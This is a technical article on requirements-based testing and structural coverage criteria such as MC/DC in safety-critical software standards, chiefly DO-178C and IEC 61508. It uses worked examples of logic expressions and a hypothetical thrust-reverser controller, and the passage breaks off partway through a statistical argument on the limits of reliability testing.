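# Requirements-based testing and structural coverage in certified safety-critical software

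## What the standards require before software counts as finished

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that moves an airliner's control surfaces, shuts down a chemical reactor or applies a train's brakes. Its developers cannot test every input. A function that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible input pairs, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. The industries that build this software have therefore written rules for when testing can stop. Each rule is a completion criterion, a stated, checkable condition under which a piece of work counts as finished.

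The standards rely mainly on two practices, requirements-based testing and structural coverage. In requirements-based testing, the tester takes the inputs and expected result of each test from a written requirement, not from the code. Structural coverage is the share of the program's statements, true-or-false decisions and parts of those decisions that a set of tests has exercised. The tests check that the software meets its specification, and the coverage measurement shows how much of the code they did not exercise.

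The rules are most detailed in aviation. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same content as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by two NASA researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the series back to 1982. The 1992 revision, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite. It expanded the grades of software, which are based on the worst effect that misbehaviour could have on an aircraft, and added tables of what is required for each grade. A joint committee finished DO-178C in November 2011, with instructions to keep it compatible with DO-178B where possible. Much of industry outside aviation relies on IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose third part covers software.

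### From a hazard to a software level

A hypothetical example is a controller that decides whether an engine's thrust reverser may open. A reverser directs the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it opens in flight, the pilots may lose control.

The work starts outside DO-178C, in a separate safety process. Safety engineers list the ways the function can fail and rate the worst outcome of each as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. These five ratings correspond to software levels A to E. A thrust reverser opening in flight is catastrophic, so software that could cause it unaided is Level A. If an independent mechanical lock also guards the reverser, the engineers may be able to justify a lower level. In their observations on DO-178C's adequacy, Holloway and Graydon list its reliance on this separate process first and its reliance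 on system requirements second. If the safety engineers misjudge the hazard, the software team can meet every objective for the wrong level.

An objective is a result that the developer must show with evidence, for example that the software requirements comply with the system requirements. The tables in DO-178C's Annex A give these totals:

| Software level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage |
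|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

The largest increase, 36 objectives, comes between Levels D and C. A Level D developer specifies what the software must do, tests the finished program against that specification and keeps its versions under control, but has to provide almost no evidence about the design or the source code. At Level C the design and the code must be checked too, which accounts for most of the added objectives. Level B adds seven more: decision coverage, and six checks that the requirements, the design and the code are verifiable or suit the computer they will run on. Level A adds two: MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), which is the strictest of the coverage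 measures, and a check on any machine code that the compiler added and that cannot be traced to a line of source code.

A Level A project does nearly the same tasks as a Level B project, but many more of them must be checked independently. In DO-178C, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item, or a suitable tool, verifies it. The author of a function's code, for instance, may not also write the independent tests of that function. At Levels C and D, the only independent objectives belong to quality assurance, the staff who audit whether the team followed its plans and who can force corrections. Level B adds thirteen independent verification objectives, mainly on whether each layer of requirements agrees with the one above, whether the code agrees with the requirements, and whether the tests reached the required coverage. Level A adds twelve more, so an independent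 person must also check the design's internal consistency, the test procedures, the test results and the coverage of the requirements.

### Requirements, code and the links between them

For the reverser, the aircraft's designers hand the software team a system requirement: the reverser must not open unless the aircraft is on the ground. The team turns this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do as seen from outside. One might be that the software permits opening only when the sensors on both main wheels report weight and the radio altimeter reads below 10 feet. From these the team derives a design and low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can write code directly from them. A low-level requirement here might fix how often the function reads its inputs and what it does with an altitude marked as invalid. The code could then come down to one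 line:

`permit := left_weight and right_weight and (altitude < 10)`

Suppose the designer decides to treat an invalid altitude as "in flight". No higher requirement mentions invalid readings, so this is a derived requirement, and DO-178C requires the team to pass it back to the safety engineers. The choice is cautious in the air, but on a wet runway a broken altimeter would prevent the pilots from using the thrust reverser.

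The team must also maintain traceability, which means recording links in both directions between system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and code, and between requirements and their tests. Reviewers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for. The links seldom form a simple tree. George Romanski, president of the verification company Verocel, said in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014) that several low-level requirements may implement one high-level requirement and that one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. The approvers who audited Verocel kept asking for explanations of such links, so the company began to attach a written commentary wherever the relation was not obvious, and to review the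 commentary like any other document.

### Tests from requirements, coverage from tests

DO-178C calls for two kinds of test case. Normal-range tests use inputs expected in service, including the edges of each range. For the reverser these would include altitudes just below and exactly at 10 feet, each wheel sensor on and off, and the transition from flight to touchdown. Robustness tests use abnormal inputs and conditions, such as an altitude marked invalid, a negative altitude, a reading that arrives late, or a restart in mid-flight. For both, the tester works out the correct answer from the requirement before running the program.

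That order matters because tests generated from the code can pass even when the code is wrong. Suppose the programmer typed `or` where the requirement needs `and`. A test-generation tool working from that code would record that one wheel sensor is enough to permit opening, use this as the expected result and report a pass. Romanski told Electronic Design that such tests violate DO-178C, because they check what the code does rather than what it should do, and that an approver should fail them. He sells a competing approach, but his reasoning holds regardless.

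Once the tests exist, the team performs a requirements coverage analysis, checking that every requirement has test cases for the normal and abnormal conditions it needs. At Level D, this analysis covers only high-level requirements, and no structural coverage analysis is required. From Level C upwards, it also covers low-level requirements, and the team then performs a structural coverage analysis by rerunning the same tests while a tool records which parts of the program they exercise.

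How much the tests must exercise depends on the level. On the one-line reverser function:

- Statement coverage (Level C) requires that every statement run at least once. A single test with the aircraft on the ground is enough.
- Decision coverage (added at Level B) requires that every decision, meaning a whole true-or-false expression, come out both true and false. A second test, in flight, completes it.
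- MC/DC (added at Level A) requires evidence that each condition, meaning each part of the decision that contains no logical operator, can by itself change the outcome. The reverser's decision has three conditions, so four tests do it: one with all three true, and one for each condition made false alone. All possible combinations would take eight.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, point out two rules that developers often misread. MC/DC applies to every logical expression in the program, including assignments like the one above, not just those in `if` statements, and a condition that appears twice in one expression counts as two conditions. Hayhurst, of NASA, and Veerhusen, of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, wrote under DO-178B, which already had the same progression from statement to decision to MC/DC coverage.

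From Level C upwards, the team must also show that its tests exercised the data passed and the calls made between components. Teams differ in how they do this. Romanski told Electronic Design that Verocel always tests functions inside the complete linked program that will fly, and counts coverage only from tests of low-level requirements. He said it was wrong to turn on the coverage tool during high-level tests and claim whatever code they happen to run. DO-178C is less strict, and does not require a team to repeat integration tests as low-level tests if they already satisfy both coverage analyses. Romanski's objection is best read as a warning about code that ran without any test checking its results.

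DO-248A, the official clarification document quoted by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, explains why the standards bodies want both analyses. Requirements-based tests, and the analysis of how well they cover the requirements, provide evidence that the software performs its intended functions. Structural coverage analysis shows that the tests verified the code to the depth its software level demands, and helps to show that the code contains no unintended functions. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also observe that developers often use MC/DC as an exit criterion for requirements-based testing. Romanski likewise described coverage as the limit that the industry agreed on, since testing could otherwise go on indefinitely.

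### What a gap in coverage may reveal

Suppose every requirement of the reverser controller has its tests, every test passes, and the coverage tool reports that one line never ran:

`if maintenance_mode then permit := true`

With this line in place, a single flag permits the reverser to deploy regardless of the sensor readings. A test that sets the flag and expects permission would be the quickest way to raise the coverage figure, but it would not explain why the line exists. DO-178C requires the team to find the cause of the coverage gap, and there are four main possibilities.

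The requirements may include a maintenance mode that lets mechanics open the reverser in a hangar, and the tests may miss this case. If so, the tester goes back to the requirement and adds a test for it.

If a programmer added the line because the mechanics asked for it and nobody wrote the need down, the requirement is missing. The team has to write it, pass it to the safety engineers as a derived requirement and test it. A safety engineer may well insist that the aircraft be stationary, in which case the code will change.

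If the line is left over from an earlier version and nothing in the program can set the flag any more, it is dead code, which is code that was left in by mistake, serves no requirement and cannot run. The team removes it, then works out which tests to repeat as a result.

Finally, the manufacturer may have kept the line on purpose for another model of aircraft. This is deactivated code, and it may stay. The team must show by analysis and tests that nothing can switch the line on by accident in the current aircraft. They must also test the line in the configuration for the model that uses it.

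Rapita Systems' *Seven Roadblocks to 100% Structural Coverage*, a white paper from a vendor of coverage tools, also lists defensive code, combinations of events that cannot occur, and errors that the compiler introduces as causes of incomplete coverage. Defensive code guards against a fault that the rest of the program should make impossible, so a test often cannot trigger it without tampering. According to the vendor, projects very rarely reach full coverage in practice. Teams usually deal with the remaining code by writing an analysis that explains why no test can reach it and why it is harmless. "100 percent coverage" in a certified project therefore means that the team has exercised or accounted for every part of the structure, and the quality of the result depends a good deal on how honest those explanations are. Neither analysis can find an omission if nobody wrote the requirement or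 the code for it.

### The final summary to the authority

Before serious development begins, the applicant submits a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification to the authority. The plan states the software level, the reasons for it and how the team intends to meet each objective. During development, the authority or engineers it has delegated may audit the requirements, trace links, tests and coverage results. At the end, the applicant submits a Software Accomplishment Summary and an index that identifies the exact version of the software and everything used to build it. The summary describes what the team did and where it departed from the plan, and includes a statement of compliance with DO-178C.

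The Software Accomplishment Summary lists the problems that remain open. Under DO-178C, software can count as finished with known defects if the applicant has met the objectives, disclosed the defects to the certification authority, and explained their effect on safety.

### IEC 61508: techniques graded by integrity level

IEC 61508 covers safety functions performed by electronic and programmable equipment, such as a valve controller that shuts off fuel when pressure rises too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety function must be, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most. DO-178C uses the reverse order, with the strictest grade first. Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. For a function that acts only when called upon, SIL 1 allows an average of one failure in every 10 to 100 demands, and SIL 4 allows one in every 10,000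 to 100,000. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in every 100 million to 1 billion hours.

For the software, IEC 61508-3 replaces these probabilities with tables of techniques. Each line names a technique and marks it, for each SIL, as recommended (R), highly recommended (HR) or without recommendation. The lines on structural coverage stand in Table B.2 of the 2010 edition. Parasoft's *Guide to Achieving Functional Safety in Industrial Automation*, from a maker of testing tools, reproduces them:

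| Structural coverage of 100% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points (every function called) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Statements | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Branches | R | R | HR | HR |
| Conditions (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |

IEC (2010) ranks structural coverage much as DO-178C does, with MC/DC as the most demanding level. Branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program, is closely related to decision coverage. The obligation is weaker than in DO-178C, though. "Highly recommended" means that a developer who omits the technique must record a reason and get the safety assessor's agreement. The four coverage lines also share one number with different letters, which marks them as alternatives from which the developer makes a justified choice. The contents list labels Annex A, which has the main tables, as normative (binding) and Annex B,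 which has the detailed tables, as informative.

Requirements-based testing corresponds to functional and black-box testing, in which the tester works from the specification rather than the code. The tables that Parasoft reproduces mark this as highly recommended at all four SILs. But recorded links from the software design to the module tests are recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2, and highly recommended only from SIL 3. Under DO-178C, the duty to trace high-level requirements to system requirements begins at Level D, the lowest level with any duties.

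IEC 61508 also requires more than tests. The developer must validate the complete system against its safety requirements and keep every item under version control. Under a checklist for assessors from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, that control also covers the verification documents, bought-in software and the tools used to build and test the product, and the assessor looks for a record of who authorised each change. The work ends with a functional safety assessment. The assessors' required independence rises with the SIL, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

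### Cars, railways and spacecraft

Standards in other industries also call for stricter coverage as the risk rises. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A, the lowest, to D. According to the toolmaker Qt, the standard recommends branch coverage at ASIL A and highly recommends it from B to D, but highly recommends MC/DC only at D.

Railway software now falls under EN 50716, which Verifysoft's *IEC/EN 61508, EN 50716, IEC/EN 60601, IEC/EN 61513, IEC/EN 61511, and DO-178* lists among the sector standards under IEC 61508. EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced, recommended branch coverage at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended it at SIL 3 and 4, according to Qt.

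NASA leaves less room for choice. *SWE-219*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, requires 100 percent MC/DC for every component that a project has identified as safety-critical, with a reviewed and approved waiver for any shortfall. The rule applies to small projects too. In a companion page, NASA accepts analysis, inspection or design review for code that tests cannot reach, and describes the tests that a project adds to close gaps as requirement-based. SWE-219 also advises projects to use tools that generate the missing MC/DC test cases, which is in tension with that description and close to what Romanski thinks an approver should reject. A project can reconcile the two if a person uses the requirements to work out the expected results for the generated inputs.

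### Objectives to meet, techniques to choose

DO-178C gives aviation developers a fixed list of objectives and lets them decide how to meet them. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee that wrote it was instructed to keep the objectives independent of any particular technology. The committee put the guidance on object-oriented programming, model-based development and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) into separate supplements. IEC 61508 instead lists methods, from which industrial developers choose a combination that suits the SIL.

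The IEC tables of techniques are imprecise where their labels are broad. RVS, a computer-safety research group in Bielefeld, complained that they list "formal methods", a label that covers hundreds of different methods, beside reliability block diagrams, which are one specific calculation. A developer could tick the formal-methods line after writing a short specification in mathematical notation or after proving the whole program correct. DO-178C's objectives avoid that vagueness, but those on coverage are hardly independent of technique, because the Level A objective names a particular measure, MC/DC.

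In practice, the difference is smaller than the two labels suggest. A Level A developer who wants to replace MC/DC has to propose an alternative and persuade the certification authority, while a SIL 4 developer who omits it has to document a reason and persuade the assessor. Still, an aviation applicant has to justify departing from a listed objective, whereas an industrial developer working below SIL 4 can choose branch coverage over MC/DC without departing from any "highly recommended" recommendation.

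### Editions in force in late 2026

DO-178C remains the current aviation standard. Its European equivalent, ED-12C, is still listed as "latest" in EUROCAE's *Software considerations in airborne systems and equipment certification* (2012), and EUROCAE's *ED-12C Corr 1* changed only minor editorial errors. EUROCAE's *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* advertises a November 2026 course on ED-12C and its four supplements. Authorities recognise the standard through their own guidance. The FAA's circular AC 20-115D (2017) accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of gaining approval, as quoted in Wikiwand's *AC 20-115*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching document, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

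The second edition of IEC 61508-3, published in April 2010 (IEC, 2010), is still in force, but a third is due to replace it. Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the third edition, lists it as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text adds requirements on regression testing, which repeats earlier tests after a change, and moves the traceability requirements from the separate development phases into one table covering the whole life of the software. The 2025 draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), kept the annex of detailed tables informative.

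## What MC/DC checks and what it misses

DO-178C and IEC 61508 both put MC/DC at the top of their coverage scales, but a developer can reach MC/DC, pass every test and still ship a wrong expression. For small expressions, one can list by hand exactly which mistakes get through, and the same lists show how much weaker the other measures are.

### Six measures on one small decision

The decision `A or B` has two conditions, A and B, each either true or false. A test gives a value to each condition, so TF means A is true and B is false. There are four possible tests, and a decision gives true or false for each, so there are 16 possible decisions on two conditions. Here `A or B` is the correct one and the other 15 are wrong.

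*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for developers and certifiers, defines six coverage measures. For each measure, the table gives a set of tests that meets it and the wrong decisions that would pass the same tests. "Xor" (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two parts is true.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests for `A or B` | Wrong decisions that also pass |
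|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Run every statement | TT | 7, including `A and B` |
| Decision | Make each decision true and false | TF, FF | 3: `A`, `A xor B`, `A and not B` |
| Condition | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT | 3: `A xor B`, `not (A and B)`, always true |
| Condition/decision | Do both of these | TT, FF | 3: `A`, `B`, `A and B` |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition alone can change the outcome | TF, FT, FF | 1: `A xor B` |
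| Multiple-condition | Try every combination of conditions | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

Apart from condition coverage, each measure implies all those above it. Decision coverage implies statement coverage because tests that take every branch run every statement on those branches. MC/DC implies condition/decision coverage because the two tests that show a condition's effect give that condition both values and produce both outcomes of the decision. Multiple-condition coverage includes every possible pair of tests, so it implies MC/DC unless some condition has no effect on the decision. Condition coverage implies neither statement nor decision coverage. The tests TF and FT give A and B both values, but the decision is never false, so code that should run on a false outcome never runs.

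Hayhurst and colleagues quote the testing author Glenford Myers, who thought statement coverage so weak as to be generally useless. They borrow a fragment of code to show why:

`if (x > 1) and (y = 0) then z := z / x`
`if (z = 2) or (y > 1) then z := z + 1`

A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement here. If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and` in the first line, the test would give the same result.

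### Why n conditions need n + 1 tests

To show that a condition affects the outcome, a tester needs an independence pair. In the strict form of MC/DC, this is two tests between which only that condition and the outcome change. One test can belong to several pairs, so n conditions can need fewer than 2n tests.

A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. If each test is a dot, and a line labelled with the condition that changes joins the two tests of each pair, the lines can never form a closed loop. Going round a loop back to the first test would mean flipping every changed condition back, but only one line flips any given condition. Without loops, n lines join at least n + 1 dots. *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion* (Chilenski, 2001), a study by a Boeing engineer for the FAA, reaches the same minimum by adding conditions one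 at a time.

If no condition appears twice, n + 1 tests are also enough. For an expression `g and h`, the tester runs the tests for `g` with `h` true and the tests for `h` with `g` true. One test, with both true, belongs to both sets, so the total is again one more than the number of conditions. The argument for `or` is the same with false in place of true. Lee (2025), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases*, gives a procedure that generates n + 1 tests directly, without first listing every combination of condition values. A commercial coverage tool confirmed that the generated tests achieved full MC/DC on all 25 trial expressions.

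Multiple-condition coverage needs 2^n tests for a decision with n conditions. An exercise by Hayhurst and colleagues uses an expression with 36 inputs, which has about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC takes 37 tests. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presents MC/DC as a way to get much of the assurance of exhaustive testing with a number of tests that grows linearly with the number of conditions.

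Most real decisions are short, though. Chilenski extracted 20,256 logical expressions from the code of five Level A systems, and 16,491 of them had a single condition. Decision coverage, MC/DC and exhaustive testing all require the same two tests for a single-condition expression, so MC/DC added nothing to decision coverage for about four fifths of the expressions. The criteria differ most on long expressions. In this sample, 296 expressions had six or more conditions, and the longest had 76.

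### A worked example: A and (B or C)

Tests now have three letters, for the values of A, B and C in order. The four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT achieve MC/DC on `A and (B or C)`, with these pairs:

- A: TTF gives true and FTF gives false.
- B: TTF gives true and TFF gives false.
- C: TFT gives true and TFF gives false.

The next table sets the correct expression beside three faulty versions, for all eight combinations.

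| Test | In the set of four? | `A and (B or C)` | `A and (B xor C)` | `(A and B) or C` | `A and B` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | yes | T | T | T | T |
| FTF | yes | F | F | F | F |
| TFF | yes | F | F | F | F |
| TFT | yes | T | T | T | F (wrong) |
| TTT | no | T | F (wrong) | T | T |
| FTT | no | F | F | T (wrong) | F |
| FFT | no | F | F | T (wrong) | F |
| FFF | no | F | F | F | F |

If the programmer typed `xor` where the requirement needs `or`, all four tests would still pass, and only TTT would expose the error. The coverage report would not reveal it either, because the same four tests achieve MC/DC on the faulty expression. Choosing a different four tests would not help. Only the pair TTF and TFF shows B's independent effect, and only the pair TFT and TFF shows C's, so every MC/DC set contains those three tests. A is true in all three, so the fourth test must have A false, and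 TTT can be included only as a fifth.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that a misplaced bracket can also go undetected. The expression `(A and B) or C` gives the right answer on all four tests, which achieve MC/DC on it too. A tester who happened to use FFT instead of FTF to show the effect of A would also have achieved MC/DC, and would have found the error.

They report better results for a wrong operator or variable. In their example of a wrong variable, the requirement is `A and B`, but the programmer codes `A and C`. Eight sets of three tests achieve MC/DC on the requirement, and six of them expose the mistake by producing a wrong result. All the tests pass in the other two sets, but with one of these the coverage tool reports a gap in the faulty code. The mistake goes undetected only with the set in which B and C have equal values in every test. Most wrong operators also show up, though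 Hayhurst and Veerhusen suggest testing all four combinations wherever developers tend to confuse `or` with `xor`.

### The same logic in two statements

Programmers often split an expression to make it easier to read:

`t := B or C`
`z := A and t`

MC/DC now applies to each statement separately. In the first statement, the tests TTF, TFF, FTF and FFT give B and C the values TF, FF, TF and FT, which include the three combinations that an `or` needs. In the second, they give A and `t` the values TT, TF, FT and FT, which include the three that an `and` needs. A coverage tool will therefore report full MC/DC on both statements. As a parallel example in the tutorial by Hayhurst and colleagues shows, the tester could even drop FTF and use only three tests, while the unsplit expression needs four.

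If the programmer forgets C and writes `t := B`, the program computes `A and B`, shown in the last column of the table. This differs from the correct expression only on TFT, which isn't in the test set, so all the tests pass and the tool still reports full MC/DC on the faulty code. Any MC/DC set for the unsplit expression would catch the fault, because it must include TFT, which belongs to the only pair that shows the effect of C.

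The requirement and the logic did not change, but weaker evidence was enough to claim 100 percent coverage after the programmer added a line break. In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2014) studied how much such differences in structure matter in practice. Testers can guard against this problem by choosing tests from the logic of the requirement, which the programmer cannot rearrange. Chilenski points out that testers can apply MC/DC to requirements as well as code, but he also found that doing so does not guarantee MC/DC on the code.

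### Why an effect must reach an output

The test FFT reaches the fault `t := B`. With B false and C true, `t` should be true, but the faulty program makes it false. The test misses this error because A is false, which makes `z` false whatever `t` is, and the test doesn't check `t` itself.

Masking occurs when one input hides the effect of another. A false input to an `and` makes the output false, so another input can affect the output only when the rest are true. A true input to an `or` makes the output true, so another input can affect the output only when the rest are false. Hayhurst and Veerhusen use these rules in a method that an auditor can carry out on paper. The auditor draws the expression as a circuit, writes the test values on every wire, and works backwards from the output, crossing out for each operator the tests whose effect another input masks. The remaining tests must include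 at least TT, TF and FT for an `and`, and FF, TF and FT for an `or`.

Their example is an exclusive or that the programmer has built from simpler operators:

`Z := (A or B) and not (A and B)`

The tests TT, TF and FT achieve MC/DC on a single `xor`, but not on this code. TT makes `A and B` true, so the `not` gives false, and the final `and` gives false whatever the `or` produces. TT therefore doesn't count for the `or`, which needs FF as well as TF and FT. With FF added, the tests cover all four combinations.

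MC/DC requires only that each condition be shown to affect its own decision's outcome, not that this outcome then affect anything a test checks. The split expression exploits this gap, since `t` is an outcome in its own right. *EQ-Robin* (Lee and Nam, 2025) mentions a refined criterion, observable MC/DC, that researchers proposed for this reason. DO-178's official clarifications, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, partly close this gap by counting code as exercised by tests only if someone also compared its behaviour with the requirement it came from.

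### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

Another programmer might write the same logic as `(A and B) or (A and C)`. Each A counts as a separate condition, so the 1992 definition of MC/DC requires the tester to change the first A while holding the second fixed, which is impossible.

Masking offers a way out. If C is false, the second bracket is false whatever A does, so the tests FTF and TTF show the effect of the first A alone. How much masking to allow is a matter of definition, and Chilenski compared three forms that applicants had used or proposed:

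- Unique-cause MC/DC allows only the condition in question to change between the two tests of a pair. This is the literal DO-178B definition.
- Unique-cause plus masking makes an exception for conditions that always change together, such as the two appearances of A. Chilenski and Miller had suggested it.
- Masking MC/DC lets any of the other conditions change, provided that their changes cannot affect the outcome.

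In the original form, `A and (B or C)`, unique-cause MC/DC allows three pairs for A, and masking allows nine because B and C can change as long as `B or C` stays true. No set of tests achieves unique-cause MC/DC for `(A and B) or (A and C)`, but unique-cause plus masking needs five tests and masking needs four. A third version joins three bracketed terms with `or`, one for each combination that makes the logic true (TFT, TTF and TTT), and each term names all three conditions. No set of tests achieves any form of MC/DC on that expression.

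This is a serious defect of the literal definition in theory, but it rarely arises in real avionics code. Five conditions allow about 4.3 billion possible functions, and Chilenski counts only 19,286 that use all five and can be written with each condition appearing once. In the avionics code he studied, however, only 72 of 20,256 expressions had conditions that always change together.

Masking MC/DC can need fewer tests than unique-cause MC/DC, which needs n + 1 tests for n conditions. A set of three tests with a true outcome and three with a false one contains nine true-false pairs, and in the best case each pair shows the effect of a different condition. The minimum for masking is therefore twice the square root of n, rounded up, which for 76 conditions is 18 tests instead of 77. But few real expressions allow smaller sets. Of the 20,030 expressions with up to six conditions for which a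 masking set exists, only 85 had one smaller than n + 1.

Masking's larger practical benefit is that it gives testers more test sets to choose from. Among expressions with six conditions, the average condition had about 4 unique-cause pairs and about 36 masking pairs, if all combinations of values are possible. The average number of minimum-size test sets was 16 for unique-cause and 1,330 for masking. Requirements-based tests are therefore much more likely to achieve masking MC/DC than unique-cause MC/DC without additional tests. Chilenski recommended masking as the standard form, and Hayhurst and colleagues judged it equal to unique-cause in finding errors.

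Lee prefers the unique-cause form because it leaves no doubt about which condition caused a change, and argues that its restriction matters little because 99.7 percent of avionics expressions repeat no condition. That is a fair reading of Chilenski's data. Lee also links masking's flexibility with "cheating", in which developers restructure code to make coverage easier to reach. The stricter form does not protect against this, because each of the split expression's two statements meets unique-cause MC/DC with tests that miss the fault `t := B`.

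Minimal sets of either kind are fragile. Lee and Nam give an expression with five conditions and a set of six tests, only one of which makes the first condition false. If the real equipment cannot reach the state that test requires, the set no longer shows that the condition affects the result. Their tool generates several equivalent sets and picks one whose tests are all possible. The thrust reverser from the previous section has a milder version of this problem. One of its four tests needs weight on both wheels and an altitude above 10 feet, which a tester can simulate on a bench but would struggle to produce with an aircraft.

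### How likely a wrong expression is to survive

Chilenski also put numbers on detection, by extending the count in the first table of this section to any number of conditions. Three conditions have 8 combinations and therefore 256 possible functions. Four tests fix the answer for four combinations and leave the other four open, so 16 functions pass all four tests, the correct one and 15 wrong ones. In general, m different tests on n conditions detect a wrong function with probability

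P = 1 − (2^(2^n − m) − 1) / 2^(2^n)

For three conditions, this gives 94 percent for MC/DC with four tests, 75 percent for decision coverage with two, and 50 percent for statement coverage with one. Longer expressions widen the gap, because they need more MC/DC tests, while two tests can still achieve decision coverage and one can achieve statement coverage. The two extremes of MC/DC differ much less. For four conditions, the unique-cause minimum of five tests gives 97 percent and the masking minimum of four gives 94. He then seeded faults into generated expressions of up to four conditions, plus some with five, and the three forms again performed almost identically.

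The 94 percent depends only on the number of tests, as Chilenski himself says, so any four different tests chosen at random would earn the same figure. He did not know whether MC/DC's rules for choosing tests beat random choice on real errors. In the worked example, the rules help with one fault and hurt with another. Every MC/DC set catches the fault that ignores C, but only half of all random sets of four tests do, because only half include TFT. Half of the random sets include TTT and so catch the mistaken `xor`, which no four-test MC/DC set catches.

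The formula also treats all 255 wrong functions as equally likely, although most of them are very different from the intended one and real mistakes tend to be close to it. The mistaken `xor` and the forgotten C each differ from the correct expression on only one of the eight input combinations, and four random tests detect an error that small 50 percent of the time. Chilenski wanted to use documented faults from airborne software, but none were available to him. His probabilities are sound for ranking the measures by the number of tests they require, but they are a poor estimate of how many real mistakes a certified project will find.

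### What no coverage measure can reveal

Chilenski sees structural coverage more as a check on the requirements-based tests than as a way to find errors. Those tests can miss whole features of a program because their author had a different design in mind. His example is a program that classifies the triangle formed by three lengths. It may check that the lengths can form a triangle either before or after classifying it. Tests that suit one design can leave parts of the other untested, and a coverage tool will show this. In his experience, the most common cause of such gaps was an undocumented design or coding decision.

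A coverage tool can only mark code that exists. Suppose the reverser's requirements say that the software must treat an invalid altitude as "in flight", and the programmer forgets to write that check. Coverage can still reach 100 percent. A test written from the requirement will fail and reveal the omission, but a test written from the code cannot, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain by quoting DO-178's clarifications. Requirements-based tests won't catch a missing requirement, however. If nobody wrote down that the engine must be at idle before the reverser moves, there will be no requirement to trace, no test to fail and no code to cover, and both coverage analyses will come out complete.

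MC/DC can also miss errors in how data values are compared. The reverser's decision contains the condition `altitude < 10`, which MC/DC requires to be true in one test and false in another. Altitudes of 0 and 30,000 feet meet that requirement, but both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `<= 10` or `< 100`. About 32 percent of the conditions in Chilenski's five systems were comparisons of this sort, and MC/DC doesn't check the comparison sign or the numbers on either side of it. He proposed an extension that tests each comparison at the boundary value and at the nearest values above and below it, which for the reverser would be 10, 11 and 9 feet. This adds about one test per comparison, and he left open whether the benefit justifies the extra testing. DO-178C relies on the normal-range tests to check these values, so catching such errors depends on a tester who reads the requirement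 carefully.

Coverage is even weaker outside decisions. If a programmer writes `x := y * y` where the requirement specifies twice `y`, a test with `y` equal to 2 still passes, because both expressions give 4. That test also covers the statement, and since the statement contains no decision, even multiple-condition coverage requires no further tests of it.

Coverage of the source code does not guarantee coverage of the machine code, because a compiler may turn one statement into several instructions with their own branches. Hayhurst and colleagues cite testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that tests with full statement coverage of logic-heavy source code might run 75 percent or less of the resulting machine code.

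Finally, these measures record which statements ran and which values conditions took, but not when. If the reverser software reads its wheel sensors once a second instead of the required fifty times, tests can still run every statement and show the effect of every condition. Every test that allows a second for the answer will also pass. On a landing, the pilots could wait up to a second longer for reverse thrust while the aircraft uses up runway.

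## Why a completed checklist is taken as evidence of safety

For the most critical software, the permitted failure rate is so low that nobody can run a test long enough to show that the software meets it. If engineers could measure the failure rate of the finished software under realistic conditions and approve it on that basis, the blind spots of coverage would matter less.

### The statistical limit on testing

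Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show this. Software doesn't wear out, but its inputs are unpredictable, so the failures they trigger occur at random. Suppose a program handles K inputs an hour and each has the same small probability p of causing a failure. The failure rate λ is then K times p, and the probability of running for T hours without a failure is about e^(−λT).

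To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10^−9 = 3 billion hours

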